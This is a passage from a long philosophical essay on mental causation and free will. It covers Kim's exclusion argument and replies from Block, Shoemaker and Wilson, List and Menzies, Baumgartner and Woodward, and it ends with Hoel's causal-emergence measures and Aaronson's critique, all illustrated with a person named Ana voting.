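These laws are weaker evidence against a soul acting on the body than they seem. They apply to isolated systems, and if a soul acted on Ana's brain, her brain would not be isolated. They also don't specify which kinds of energy exist. In 1988 W. D. Hart proposed that psychic energy exists and can turn into physical energy and back without changing the total. C. D. Broad had suggested in 1925 that a mind might only redistribute the energy already in the brain. In 1981 Edward Averill and B. F. Keating searched the candidate laws for one that physicists had confirmed and that would also keep souls from acting on bodies, and found none.

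The case for completeness rests mainly on the no-gap argument, an induction from cases that scientists can study closely to cases they cannot. Nobody has traced every cause through the vast number of cells involved in one human decision, and strong emergentists think that completeness fails in just such complicated systems. Lynne Rudder Baker has argued that if completeness conflicts with explaining what people do by their beliefs and wants, we should give up completeness, because those explanations are better established than any abstract principle. But physiologists have studied nerve and muscle for well over a century without finding an impulse that started with no physical cause, and anyone who expects to find one in Ana's motor cortex should explain why it would occur there and not in the squid.

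### If minds lose their causal power, so do landslides

Nothing in Kim's reasoning depends on M being mental. When a landslide blocks a river, its size and speed supervene on the movements of a huge number of molecules, and those movements suffice for the blockage. If being distinct from a sufficient cause is enough to rule out Ana's judgment as a cause, it should also be enough to rule out the landslide. By the same reasoning, infections don't cause fevers and hearts don't pump blood. In Harris's coffee example, if his conscious choice did nothing because neural events sufficed, then the neural events did nothing either, because chemical events sufficed for their supposed effects. Someone who accepts the exclusion argument in this general form cannot say "my brain made me do it", because the argument also rules out brains as causes.

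Philosophers disagree about whether this should comfort nonreductive physicalists. Jerry Fodor and Baker find it encouraging. They reason that geologists are plainly right that landslides have effects, so something must be wrong with the argument. Louise Antony thinks the causal claims of geologists and biologists are not sacrosanct and have to fit with the best metaphysics. Kim thinks that nobody seriously doubts that minds have effects, and that the question is how they could. That seems fair, because the landslide example is a good reason to believe that the argument fails somewhere but doesn't show where.

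Block takes the point further by noting that physicists do not know whether nature has a bottom level. The particles they now treat as elementary may have parts, which have parts in turn, without end. If properties at each level lost their causal power to the properties below them and there were no lowest level, nothing would cause anything.

Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing in court that physicists have not settled whether there is a bottom level, so by Kim's reasoning they have not settled whether anything causes anything, and so nobody knows that cancer causes death. No court should accept this defence, and Block concludes that the exclusion principle is false. He adds that endless divisibility is a serious possibility in physics and would leave the medical evidence intact, whereas the merely sceptical suggestion that the universe might have begun five seconds ago would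 undermine all the evidence that cancer kills. Educated people once took it for granted that matter was infinitely divisible, and they still believed in causes of death.

In his first reply, Kim distinguishes levels from orders. A thing's level depends on its size, so Ana is at a higher level than her neurons, and they are at a higher level than their molecules. Her judgment and the neural activity that realizes it are both properties of Ana, so they are on the same level but of different orders. Kim says exclusion operates between orders, not levels, so no causal power passes down from Ana to her neurons. Large things can have powers that none of their parts has. A ten-kilogram table can make a scale read ten, which neither its six-kilogram top nor its four-kilogram pedestal can do alone.

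The example helps less than it seems to, because the table's weight supervenes on the top and pedestal together, and together they can make the scale read ten. Block also points out that the problem returns if we talk only about Ana's own properties. Her psychological properties supervene on her neurological ones, which supervene on her biochemical ones, and so on down to whatever particle physicists describe. All of these properties belong to Ana, so if causal power passes from each to the next, her psychological properties lose it even though it stays at her level. Kim grants that his distinction does not solve the exclusion problem within a level.

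Kim's fuller reply relies on identity. He thinks being water is the same thing as being made of H₂O molecules suitably arranged. Water therefore cannot lose its causal powers to H₂O, just as Ana cannot lose hers to the woman in the third row if Ana is that woman. If being a certain kind of neuron is likewise identical to having a certain chemical make-up, and similar identities hold at every level below, then causal power never drains away, even if there is no lowest level. Whether Ana's decision keeps its causal powers in the same way depends on whether it is identical to something physical.

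### Making the judgment and the neurons one thing

Kim's method for finding such identities, functional reduction, first defines a mental state by its typical causes and effects. To be in pain, for example, is to be in some state that injury brings on and that leads to wincing, distress and a wish for it to stop. Scientists then look for the state that fits this description in a given kind of creature. If that state in humans is a certain pattern of cortical activity, then for a human to be in pain is to have that pattern of activity. The pain is then not a separate event that the cortical activity could exclude as a cause.

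The method suits decisions well. Suppose that Ana's deciding to vote is her being in a state that results from weighing the motion and then guides her arm upward. If that state is P*, then her decision is P*, and if P* raises her arm, so does her decision.

Kim does not think the method works for everything. He thinks two people could react alike in every way even though one sees red as the other sees green. If so, how a colour looks or a pain feels is not settled by what it typically causes. Kim thinks nothing else could reduce such qualities either, so he concludes that they have no causal power of their own. This is why the book's title refers only to something near physicalism. On this view, if Ana's shoulder aches and she lowers her arm, the state produced by her injury causes the movement, but the way the ache feels does not. Many people will see this as a serious loss, but it leaves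 nearly all of her agency in place.

The main objection to identifying mental states with physical ones is multiple realizability. A human and a shark can both be hungry, but different processes make up their hunger, and hunger cannot be identical to both. Kim replies that each case of hunger is identical to whatever realizes it on that occasion, and that "hunger" is a concept covering several different properties. He compares pain to jade, a name for two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, and what is true of one need not be true of the other. He also argues that a law about human pain gives no reason to expect the same of a Martian with a differently wired brain.

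Block answers with the example of rigidity. Diamond is a crystal and glass is not, and they break differently, but while they stay rigid they obey the same laws of motion. Conservation of angular momentum, which explains why a bicycle turns when its rider leans, holds for rigid bodies whatever their molecular structure. It would be odd to say that rigidity is several properties, or that it explains nothing.

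Supporting a motion seems more like rigidity than like jade. Thirty people may vote for a motion because they think it will save money, although the neural patterns behind that thought differ somewhat from person to person. They will all change their votes if someone shows them that it won't. Kim could say that human brains are similar enough to share a property, but he would have to say the same about Ana's brain this week and next week. The more finely he divides the property, the less he can explain why the thirty behave alike.

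List and Menzies also have a weaker objection to identity. They say that people can rationally control their intentions but not their brain states, partly because they are seldom aware of their brain states. But a cook can control the temperature of a soup without having heard of molecular motion, even though temperature is molecular motion. Similarly, Ana may control P* by making up her mind, without knowing that she is controlling it.

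Donald Davidson defended token physicalism, a milder version of the identity reply. On this view, Ana's judging the motion good is a single event with both a mental property and a neural one, so there is only one cause. But an event has its effects because of only some of its properties. If a singer breaks a glass by shrieking "Peace and quiet", the glass breaks because of the sound's pitch and loudness, not the meaning of the words. Critics of Davidson worry that Ana's judgment likewise raises her arm because of its electrical properties, and that its being a judgment in favour of the motion makes no difference.

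To meet this worry, John Heil, David Robb and others identify the mental and physical properties themselves, understood as tropes. A trope is a particular instance of a property, such as the redness of this apple, which no other apple can have, however similar its colour. On their view, Ana's support for the motion and the activity of her neurons are the same trope. Multiple realizability is no obstacle, because it concerns types of trope. Other people's support for the motion can belong to the same mental type as Ana's but to different physical types.

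Critics revive the problem by asking whether the trope raises Ana's arm as a mental trope or as a physical one. A defender can reply that this question goes too far. We can ask which feature of the shriek broke the glass, and the answer is its pitch and loudness. It is much less clear that it makes sense to ask which feature of the loudness broke it. The reply works if the mental type classifies the trope by what it does. If the type depends partly on things outside Ana, such as the history of the words in which she thinks about the motion, the critics' question still needs an answer.

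### A share in the realizer's powers

Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson try to keep Ana's judgment distinct from its realizer while giving it real effects. On their account, a mental property's causal powers, the things it enables its bearer to bring about, are a subset of its realizer's powers. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, pain gives a creature the power to wince and groan. The firing of the nerve fibres that realize the pain gives the creature the same power, along with others unrelated to pain, such as the power to tip a very sensitive scale or nourish a hungry lion.

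This view gives judgments something like the part-whole relation that baseballs have and judgments seemed to lack. The powers of Ana's support for the motion are among the powers of her neural state, even though neurons are not parts of her support. Shoemaker compares the case to a salvo of shots fired at Smith, only one of which hits him. Both the salvo and the shot killed him, and nobody thinks that either one prevents the other from being a cause. The view also makes sense of multiple realizability. Two different neural patterns can both realize support for the motion because each has the same subset of powers.

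One objection is that if the whole neural state that realizes Ana's judgment is enough to raise her arm, it seems to make no difference that some of the state's powers also belong to the judgment. The salvo example suggests a reply, because the salvo kills Smith only by including the fatal shot, and the shots that miss contribute nothing. Likewise, if the neural state raises Ana's arm through exactly those powers that belong to her judgment, and its power to nourish a lion contributes nothing, it would be strange to credit the neural state but not the judgment.

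Paul Audi raises a harder difficulty. If the judgment and the neural state each have the power to raise Ana's arm, there seem to be two such powers in her, and double causation returns. Wilson can reply that both properties share one power. But then it is natural to say, as trope theorists do, that the judgment and the neural state are one thing on this occasion. Shoemaker and Wilson's view then begins to look like an identity view about particular cases with a different account of types. Other critics object that wholes depend on their parts, so a physical state with a mental part would depend on something mental, whereas physicalists hold that the mental depends on the physical.

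An advocate of the view must also explain which subsets count. The power to raise an arm and the power to feed a lion together form a subset of the neural state's powers, but nobody thinks there is a property consisting of just those two. The advocate needs a reason to treat the powers of Ana's judgment differently. Perhaps it is that this subset recurs in people whose neural states otherwise differ, and explains why they behave alike. If so, the case for the judgment as a cause depends more on patterns in what people do than on its powers forming a subset.

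### The same dispute about free will

Bernstein and Wilson (2016), in *Free Will and Mental Quausation*, argue that the problems of mental causation and free will are special cases of one problem. That problem is whether a mental event can have effects as the type of event it is, for instance as a pain, a belief about something, or a free choice, when there are reasons to think its type is irrelevant. "Quausation" comes from *qua*, Latin for "as". The same question arises about the meaning of the singer's words.

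Bernstein and Wilson pair positions in the debates about free will and mental causation. Hard determinists hold that the past determines what people do and that free choice is therefore an illusion. Their counterparts are eliminativist physicalists, who hold that physical events settle everything and that there are therefore no mental states. Soft determinists are compatibilists who accept determinism. Their counterparts are nonreductive physicalists, who think that Ana's intention can be a cause even though a physical state determines it. Bernstein and Wilson use the pairing to argue against hard determinism and to identify a strategy shared by very different forms of soft determinism.

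The comparison is a challenge for people who treat the two debates differently. Few people who learn that neural activity suffices for a decision conclude that nobody has ever decided anything. Someone who finds that inference too quick should ask why it is better to conclude that nobody has ever chosen freely because the past suffices for a choice. Soft determinists can also use a strategy like Shoemaker and Wilson's. The complete history that led to Ana's vote includes the formation of the continents, but also her listening to the debate and weighing what she heard. They can say that the vote is free because of her listening and weighing, and that the rest of the history does not make it unfree.

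But the two cases differ in their timing. Kim's exclusion principle applies only to causes that occur at the same moment, such as Ana's judgment and the neural activity that realizes it. The state of the world in 1900 led to her vote through her judgment, as a lit fuse sets off a charge through a detonator, and her judgment, like the detonator, still had an effect. A hard determinist who wants to show that the past took the decision away from Ana therefore cannot rely on Kim's principle and needs some other premise, such as that she is free only if she could have decided differently given exactly the same past.

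## Mental causes as the ones that make a difference

The exclusion principle sounds most plausible when we picture causes as pushing, but much of what people call causing involves no push. If one billiard ball supplies all the motion another gains, no other ball can have supplied any. Likewise, if neurons supply all the motion of Ana's arm, her intention can't have supplied any. But a gardener who forgets to water his tomatoes causes their death, although nothing passes from him to the plants. He causes it because they would have lived if he had watered them.

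Philosophers call the kind of causation in the billiard ball example "production" and the kind in the gardener example "difference-making". Kim had production in mind when he defended the exclusion principle. List and Menzies think that the causes of human action are difference-makers, and that the principle is false of difference-makers.

### The pigeon and the flask

In 1992 Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck at red targets and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, and its being red depended on its being scarlet, so the exclusion principle implies that its being red didn't cause the peck. Yablo thought the cause was its being red rather than its being scarlet. "Scarlet" is too specific, because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson target, and "coloured" is too general, because she would have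 ignored a blue one. Yablo called a cause proportional to its effect when it includes about as much detail as matters to the effect.

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turned this idea into a test. C is a difference-making cause of E if two conditionals are true:

- The positive conditional: if C occurred, E would occur.
- The negative conditional: if C did not occur, E would not occur.

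We judge a conditional by taking the situations where its "if" clause holds, picking out those most like the actual one, and checking whether its "then" clause holds in all of them. List and Menzies count situations that differ only trivially from the actual one as among the most like it. Otherwise the positive conditional would be true whenever C and E had both occurred, so it would rule out no candidate causes.

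Their drug example shows how the conditionals work together. A dose of 150 milligrams or more cures an illness, and a smaller dose does not. A patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. "She took more than 50 milligrams" fails the positive conditional, since similar patients who took 100 stayed ill. "She took exactly 150 milligrams" fails the negative one, since 200 would also have cured her. "She took at least 150 milligrams" passes both.

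The same test gives a counterexample to the exclusion principle. Water boils in a closed flask and the pressure breaks the glass. The exact positions and motions of all the molecules at that moment were sufficient for the break, and the boiling supervened on them. The boiling satisfies both conditionals, because the flask would still have broken if the water had been boiling with its molecules arranged slightly differently, and would have stayed whole if the water had not been boiling. The exact arrangement does not satisfy the negative conditional, because a slightly different arrangement would also have broken the flask. List and Menzies grant that a particular group of molecules may have produced the break, but the boiling made the difference, even though the break also had a sufficient physical cause.

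### Ana's intention and her exact brain state

Suppose that when the chair calls for votes, Ana's brain could be in any of five states. A real brain could be in vastly more.

| Brain state | Intention it realizes | Likeness to the actual state | Ana's hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | to raise her hand | a few neurons fire slightly earlier | goes up |
| B (actual) | to raise her hand | the same | goes up |
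| C | to raise her hand | a few neurons fire slightly later | goes up |
| D | to keep it down | many neurons fire differently | stays down |
| E | to keep it down | many neurons fire differently | stays down |

In the nearest situations in which Ana intends to raise her hand, her brain is in A, B or C, and her hand goes up. In the nearest situations in which she doesn't intend to, her brain is in D or E, and her hand stays down. Both conditionals are true, so her intention is a difference-making cause of the movement.

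For the exact state B, the positive conditional is true, since her hand goes up whenever her brain is in B. The negative conditional is false, because if her brain had not been in B, it would most likely have been in A or C, and her hand would still have gone up.

Neuroscientists have found something like the top three rows in monkeys. Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded from neurons in a region that encodes plans to reach for things. A computer program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5 percent of the time. Very different sequences of firing can have the same average rate, so one intention can correspond to many exact firing patterns.

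List and Menzies call the link between intention and movement realization-insensitive when the movement would still occur under some small changes in how the brain realizes the intention. They prove that a higher-level state is a difference-making cause, and its realizer is not, exactly when the higher-level state passes both conditionals and the link is realization-insensitive. In this case, which they call downwards exclusion, the intention excludes the exact brain state as a cause, whereas in Kim's argument the physical state excludes the mental one.

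This result does not always hold. Suppose Ana has a nerve injury, so that only firing pattern B gets a signal through to her arm, and with A or C her hand would stay down. Then B passes the negative conditional. Whether her intention is also a cause depends on how close A and C are to the actual situation. If they are among the situations most like the actual one, the intention fails the positive conditional and only B is a cause. If B is stable enough that A and C are somewhat remote, the intention passes too, and both are causes. Similarly, if a pigeon were trained to peck only at scarlet, "red" would be too general. So difference-making does not guarantee that Ana's intention is a cause. Experimenters have to check whether people with an intention reliably do the thing and people without it do not.

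### Does the brain state really lose?

Downwards exclusion also depends on what, if anything, we assume would replace B. Moore, in *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory*, notes that Karen Bennett and Jens Harbecke would remove a realizer without replacing it. If nothing realizes Ana's intention once B is gone, her hand stays down, and B passes the negative conditional after all. Replacing B with A is the smaller change, which favours List and Menzies. But a physiologist who silences a group of neurons to see what they do also removes a realizer without replacing it, and it would be odd to say that she learns nothing about causes.

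Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy*, make a broader objection. They prefer James Woodward's theory, on which X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is, roughly, a change made to X from outside that does not affect Y by any other route. Changing the target from scarlet to blue would stop Sophie pecking, so its being scarlet was a cause, and so was its being red. In the same way, both B and Ana's intention are causes of the movement. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri think proportionality is a good requirement for explanations, since citing the scarlet wrongly suggests that crimson would not have worked, but they don't think this stops the scarlet from being a cause.

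Woodward largely agrees. In *Proportionality* (2021) he discusses a case from Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober in which one quantity takes the value 6 whenever another is either 3 or 22. If the second quantity is 3, this seems to cause the first to be 6, even though 22 would have had the same effect. Woodward therefore treats proportionality as a matter of degree. "The target's being coloured caused the pecking" is false, because Sophie ignores blue, whereas "The scarlet caused it" only leaves out something worth knowing. Most people's judgments seem to fit this more relaxed view. In the three experiments of *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo found that people without philosophical training were willing to count both a higher-level property and its realizers as causes, and saw nothing wrong with the resulting double causation.

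*Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* puts the complaint more strongly, calling the proportionality requirement a bug and warning defenders of mental causation not to rely on it. This isn't a serious problem for Ana, because she needs only her intention to be a cause, not her brain state to be ruled out as one. Her intention is a cause on Woodward's relaxed criterion as well as on List and Menzies's strict one. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri themselves conclude that the mistake in Kim's argument is the exclusion principle.

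### What is left for physics to explain

Bermúdez and Cahen (2015), in *Mental Causation and Exclusion*, argue that downwards exclusion commits Menzies to denying the completeness of the physical, which a physicalist needs. If Ana's intention causes the movement and the intention's realizer does not, then a physical event has no physical cause. They consider three ways to avoid this conclusion.

1. Menzies can accept the violation. But then physicists could not in principle account for the movement of an arm, which is what Descartes believed.
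2. He can weaken completeness, so that every physical effect needs only a sufficient physical condition, which may not be a cause. Bermúdez and Cahen then ask what explains the movement. If the intention does, we must go outside physics to explain a physical event. If the realizer does, we have to accept an explanation that fails the test "without this, the effect would not have occurred".
3. He can say that mental causes are always realization-sensitive, so that intention and realizer are both causes. But then slightly different brain states could not have the same result, and the multiple realizability that made people distinguish minds from brains would be gone, at least in our world and those near it.

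Menzies accepted that physical effects need not always have physical difference-makers. This does not conflict with completeness, which List and Menzies had always stated in terms of sufficient physical conditions. The state of Ana's neurons is still sufficient for her arm's rising, so nobody has to add a soul's contribution to predict the movement from her brain. The second way out therefore seems open, despite the dilemma about explanation, because "why did her arm go up?" can be two questions with compatible answers. Someone who wants to know why it rose along exactly this path, at exactly this moment, needs the details of B. Someone who wants to know why it rose at all, rather than staying in her lap, will learn more from her intention.

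The physicalist can also point out that the state of being in A, B or C passes both conditionals, just as the intention does. If that state counts as physical, the movement has a physical difference-maker too, and Kim would say that the state is the intention. List answers that if a brain has infinitely many possible states, there are uncountably many sets of those states. A language built from finite expressions has only countably many descriptions, so almost all the sets have no description in the language of physics. He thinks it very unlikely that the set belonging to a given intention has one.

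The argument shows that most sets of states have no physical description, but intentions are not randomly chosen sets, so they may still have one. The set of gas arrangements that share a temperature, for example, has a short physical description, and Andersen's average firing rates may be a first approximation to such a description of a monkey's plans. An identity theorist can therefore use the difference-making test just as List can, and on either view Ana's intention raises her arm.

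Lei Zhong and Tuomas Pernu, however, use a similar pair of conditionals to conclude that Ana's judgment that the motion is good may cause her decision without causing the particular neural activity that realizes it, since different neural activity could have realized the same decision. Moore objects that this leaves the judgment open to another of Kim's exclusion arguments, named after the theologian Jonathan Edwards, who held that God creates the universe afresh at every moment. The neural activity that realizes Ana's decision is sufficient for the decision at that moment, so her earlier judgment seems irrelevant.

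Moore himself rejects the conclusion. The marble of Michelangelo's *David* determines the statue's present shape, but Michelangelo still carved it. Moore adds that some things are what they are because of their causes. A burn from a tanning lamp may be exactly like one from the sun, but it is not a sunburn. Similarly, Ana's movement would not be an action if nothing like an intention had led to it. On this view, being an action, like being a genuine El Greco, depends on history as well as present physical make-up.

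### Can anyone test what an intention does?

Woodward's theory appeals to philosophers partly because it resembles what experimenters do. Michael Baumgartner argues that, taken strictly, it implies that intentions do nothing. An intervention has to be clean. If doctors give a drug mainly to their fitter patients, more of those patients may recover because they are fit, so the trial is not a clean test of the drug. Tossing a coin to decide who gets it is better, because the coin has no connection with fitness. Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, applies this requirement to mental causes. In Ana's case the argument runs:

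1. If her intention causes the movement, it must be possible to change the intention without also changing any cause of the movement that works by a separate route.
2. The neural activity that realizes her intention causes the movement.
3. The neural activity is distinct from the intention, and neither causes the other, because supervenience is not causation. So the neural activity works by a separate route.
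4. Nobody can change the intention without changing the neural activity.
5. So her intention does not cause the movement.

The argument is valid, and it does not need the exclusion principle. Baumgartner does not accept its conclusion, because he thinks scientists should find out which higher-level things have effects. He takes the argument to show that either Woodward's theory is too strict or mental states are reducible to physical ones.

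Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that arguments of this kind hold the wrong things fixed. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that an intervention on a higher-level state also changes its realizer correspondingly, and that the realizer, unlike fitness in the badly run trial, is not a confounder. This seems right. A patient can be fit with or without the drug, so we can ask what the drug does when fitness stays the same, but it makes no sense to ask what Ana would do if she lost her intention while her brain stayed exactly as it was. The strict requirement would also imply that heating a gas never bursts its container, unless temperature is identical to some property of the molecules, since nobody can heat a gas and leave its molecules moving as before.

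Baumgartner considers two ways of relaxing the theory. If it applies only where clean interventions are possible, it doesn't apply to Ana, so it can't support the nonreductive physicalists' claim that her intention is a cause. If it exempts realizers from the things we must hold fixed, it permits mental causes, but no experiment can establish that there are any. Every change to an intention also changes the brain, and the results would be the same if only the brain change had effects. *Fat-handed Interventions, Downward Causation and the Limits of Interventionism* (2025), a conference paper, makes the same point. An intervention is fat-handed when it changes other possible causes along with its target. The paper argues that the results of every intervention on the mind fit epiphenomenalism as well as they fit mental causation, so choosing between them requires metaphysical assumptions.

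No experiment could separate the two views. The epiphenomenalist agrees that Ana's hand goes up if she intends to raise it and stays down if she does not, and that this would be so whichever of her usual brain states realized the intention. He also agrees that someone could have kept her hand down by persuading her that the motion was foolish. Woodward has argued that conflicting causal claims must make different predictions about some possible intervention, and that otherwise one or both lack a clear sense. By that standard, it is hard to see what the epiphenomenalist is still denying when he can say only that the intention makes a difference without producing anything.

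### Is making a difference enough?

Kim holds that production is a stronger relation than dependence and that the problem of mental causation is about production. Someone who agrees may feel that List and Menzies have changed the subject. Ana wanted to hear that she *made* her arm move, not merely that its movement depends on her intention.

Kim's comparison with the shadows of a moving car helps show how much Ana already gains from dependence. If someone shone a torch on the road and removed one shadow, the next would still appear, so the shadows fail the difference-making test. Ana's judgment passes it, because if someone changed her mind during the debate, her decision would change too.

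List and Menzies also complain that nobody has explained what production is. Kim borrows the idea from Elizabeth Anscombe, who treated it as basic. Woodward once suggested that one event produces another when the second would follow the first under a wide range of conditions. But a man who takes a contraceptive pill will not get pregnant under any conditions, and the pill is not the cause. When a well-controlled experiment shows that one thing makes a difference to another, scientists take this as evidence of causation without also looking for production.

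Physiology gives a further reason not to insist on production. In 2000 Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that nerves make muscles contract by removing an obstacle. When a signal arrives, calcium floods the muscle fibre and shifts a protein that was keeping two kinds of filament apart. The filaments then pull past each other, using energy already stored in the muscle. If causes had to push or pass on energy, Ana's motor neurons would not cause her arm to rise either. A critic who requires her intention to work in that way is therefore holding it to a stricter standard than we apply to neurons.

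The critic is right that difference-making is not sufficient for agency. Ana's dread of speaking in public might make her hand shake, and the dread would satisfy both conditionals, but the shaking is not something she does. Requiring causes to produce their effects would not fix this, since dread could also produce the shaking. Agency depends on which mental state causes the behavior and how, which is a separate question from whether mental states can be causes at all.

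### Could she have kept her hand down?

Free will, on List's account, also requires more than one option, and he argues that Ana can have options even if the laws of physics are deterministic. Suppose that as the debate ends, her brain and surroundings are in one of two physical states, X or Y. They differ so slightly that they make up the same state of Ana as an agent: she has heard both sides and has not decided. The laws then work as follows:

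| Physical state | State of Ana as an agent | What physical law leads to |
|---|---|---|
| X | undecided | she forms the intention to vote, and her hand goes up |
| Y | undecided | she forms the intention to abstain, and her hand stays down |

There is no branching at the physical level, because X leads to one outcome and Y to another, but there is at the level of agents, because "undecided" can lead to either. List draws larger maps of the same kind to prove that determinism at one level does not imply determinism at a coarser one. He concludes that whether a system is deterministic depends on the level at which we describe it, and that we should determine a person's options at the level of persons.

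An obvious objection is that the branching exists only because the second column leaves things out, and leaving things out of a description doesn't change what it describes. If Ana was in X, her hand was going to go up, and anyone who calls her undecided just doesn't know which state she was in.

List's main reply is an argument from indispensability. When two taxi drivers take him to two different stations on two days, nobody could explain in purely physical terms what the journeys have in common, but we can easily explain it by treating the drivers as agents who understood where he wanted to go. Economists, psychologists and anthropologists all explain behaviour this way, and they describe people as choosing among several options. List thinks we should accept as real whatever our best explanations cannot do without, as long as it is compatible with the rest of science. He also points out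 that the objector has only repeated that the physical level is deterministic, which List never denied. The objector also cannot assume that the lowest level settles the matter, because there may be no lowest level. List and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels could alternate between determinism and indeterminism without contradiction.

This reply works better for intentions than for options. Nobody has found a way to explain votes without mentioning what voters want, but it is less clear that anyone needs real branching. Gideon Rosen asked whether the human sciences need only assume that people *believe* they have several options. List answers that economists distinguish the options a shopper has from the ones she notices, so options cannot just be beliefs. That is a fair answer to Rosen, but an economist might instead call an option available when the shopper would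 get it if she chose it. Such options exist in a deterministic world without branching, and they seem to be all that economic explanations need. List rejects this reading because he thinks it weakens free will, a reason that comes from ethics and common sense, not from the success of economics.

The map also raises a worry about luck, which Alfred Mele has pressed against List. If the undecided Ana could have gone either way, and nothing about her as an agent settled which, her vote looks like an accident. List replies that having options is different from behaving randomly. Ana may endorse voting for the motion and act on that endorsement, even though abstaining was possible. Her intention still satisfies the two conditionals, because they concern only the nearest situations, and the possibility of abstaining may lie further off. This explains how her hand can be under her control, but it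 does less to explain why she came to endorse one option if her reasons were the same in X and Y.

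## Measuring causation at higher levels

Ana has several options on List's map because it leaves out physical detail. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel points out that leaving out detail can also make things more predictable. If single neurons fire somewhat at random but the randomness cancels out across a group, the group may behave reliably even though no neuron in it does. Hoel thinks that in such cases the coarse description captures more causation than the fine one, and he has proposed ways to measure how much more.

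Difference-making tests of the kind List and Menzies use show only whether something is a cause. Measuring causation numerically at each level would allow comparisons between levels. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, built small model systems whose fine-scale parts completely determined their coarse-scale behaviour. The coarse description still sometimes scored higher on their measure of causation, a result they called causal emergence. If brains work this way, and Ana's intentions are among their coarse states, someone could try to use a calculation to answer the claim that her neurons do all the causing.

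### Eight states and one bit

The 2013 score, effective information, is a number of bits. One bit is what we learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To find the score, an experimenter would put a system into each of its possible states equally often, and record each time which state came next. Then:

effective information = H(average effect) − average H(effect)

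The "effect" of a state is the list of probabilities for what follows it. H is entropy, which measures the uncertainty in that list. It is zero if one outcome is certain and log₂ n if n outcomes are equally likely. The score is high when each state reliably leads to a particular next state and different states lead to different ones. The score is zero when the starting state makes no difference, either because the next state is random or because all states lead to the same one.

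*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) describes a system with eight states. From any of states 1 to 7, it moves to one of those seven, each with probability 1/7. Once in state 8, it stays there. We can imagine that states 1 to 7 are firing patterns that each make up Ana's intention to vote, and that state 8 makes up an intention to abstain. Noise in her neurons would keep shuffling her among the first seven.

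At the fine level, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The experimenter chooses each state one time in eight. Afterwards the system is again in each state one time in eight, because 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/8. The entropy of the average effect is therefore log₂ 8, or 3 bits.
2. Each of states 1 to 7 leaves seven equally likely outcomes, with an entropy of log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. State 8 leaves no uncertainty. The average is 7/8 × 2.81, or about 2.46 bits.
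3. The effective information is 3 − 2.46, or about 0.54 bits.

If we group the first seven patterns into one state, "intends to vote", the system has two states, and each always leads to itself. If the experimenter chooses each state half the time, the entropy of the average effect is 1 bit. Nothing is subtracted, because each state has only one possible effect, so the effective information is also 1 bit. Hoel counts the increase over the ungrouped system, a little under half a bit, as causal emergence.

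He explains the gain by comparing coarse states to the codes that engineers use on noisy lines. Suppose a line carries eight symbols but scrambles the first seven among themselves. If a sender uses all eight, many of her messages arrive garbled. If she treats the first seven as a single symbol, she has only two symbols, but both always arrive correctly. In the same way, noise can move Ana from one firing pattern to another without changing what she intends.

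A coarse description can score higher than the full one even without noise. Hoel also describes a network of six switches, each of which turns on only if both of its inputs are on. Nothing in it is random, but many of its states lead to the same next state, so the starting state often makes no difference to what happens next. The full description scores 2.43 bits and the best coarse one scores 3.

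### How often to choose state 8

This result is puzzling, because anyone who knows Ana's exact firing pattern can work out which group it belongs to. How could knowing less be more informative? The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found the answer in the step where the experimenter chooses the starting states. In the fine calculation she chooses state 8 one time in eight, and in the coarse one she chooses it half the time. If she chooses it equally often in both, the difference disappears:

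| How often she chooses state 8 | Score for the eight exact states | Score for the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One time in eight | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compared the 0.54 at the top left with the 1 at the bottom right. Aaronson calls this a "normalization issue" in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. He says that once the two sets of choices match, the exact state always predicts the future at least as well as the group does. In this example they predict it equally well because the seven grouped states have identical effects.

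In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) defend choosing the states at each level equally often. Someone who wants to know what a light switch does compares "up" with "down" and gives them equal weight, without counting the atoms in the switch. That is a good reason to choose state 8 half the time when asking what Ana's intention does. But the table shows that the exact firing patterns, chosen in those same proportions, also carry one bit. So the light switch example supports Hoel's figure for the coarse level, but not his claim that the coarse level beats the fine one.

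It is also unclear whether an actual brain would be in the two coarse states equally often. An engineer can choose which symbols to send to get the most out of a noisy line, but nobody chooses Ana's brain states this way. Hoel answered in 2016 that nature may sometimes push a system into its coarse states with the right frequencies. A debate might do this to Ana, since arguments push her toward voting or abstaining and not toward a particular firing pattern. Researchers would have to observe whether it pushes her into each state equally often.

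Aaronson accepts that there are higher-level causes. He says that he scratched his nose because it itched, not because of the Standard Model of particle physics, and that even the strictest reductionist can agree. He objects to treating this as a problem for reductionism.

### The 2025 revision

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel 2025), published in the journal *Patterns* as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel 2026), replaced effective information with a new measure. Hoel had become dissatisfied with effective information because it assumed equal choices and picked out a single level as the one that mattered. Under the old measure, the fine level could no longer count as a cause, which would have reversed Kim's exclusion argument without explaining why causes at different levels should compete.

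The new measure builds on the familiar ideas of sufficiency and necessity. A cause is sufficient to the degree that the effect is likely when the cause occurs, and necessary to the degree that the effect is unlikely when it does not. For a whole system, Hoel uses determinism, which is high when each state reliably leads to one particular state, and degeneracy, which is high when many states lead to the same ones. The score is determinism minus degeneracy and runs from 0 to 1. In the eight-state example, the score is 0.18 for the exact states and 1 for the two groups.

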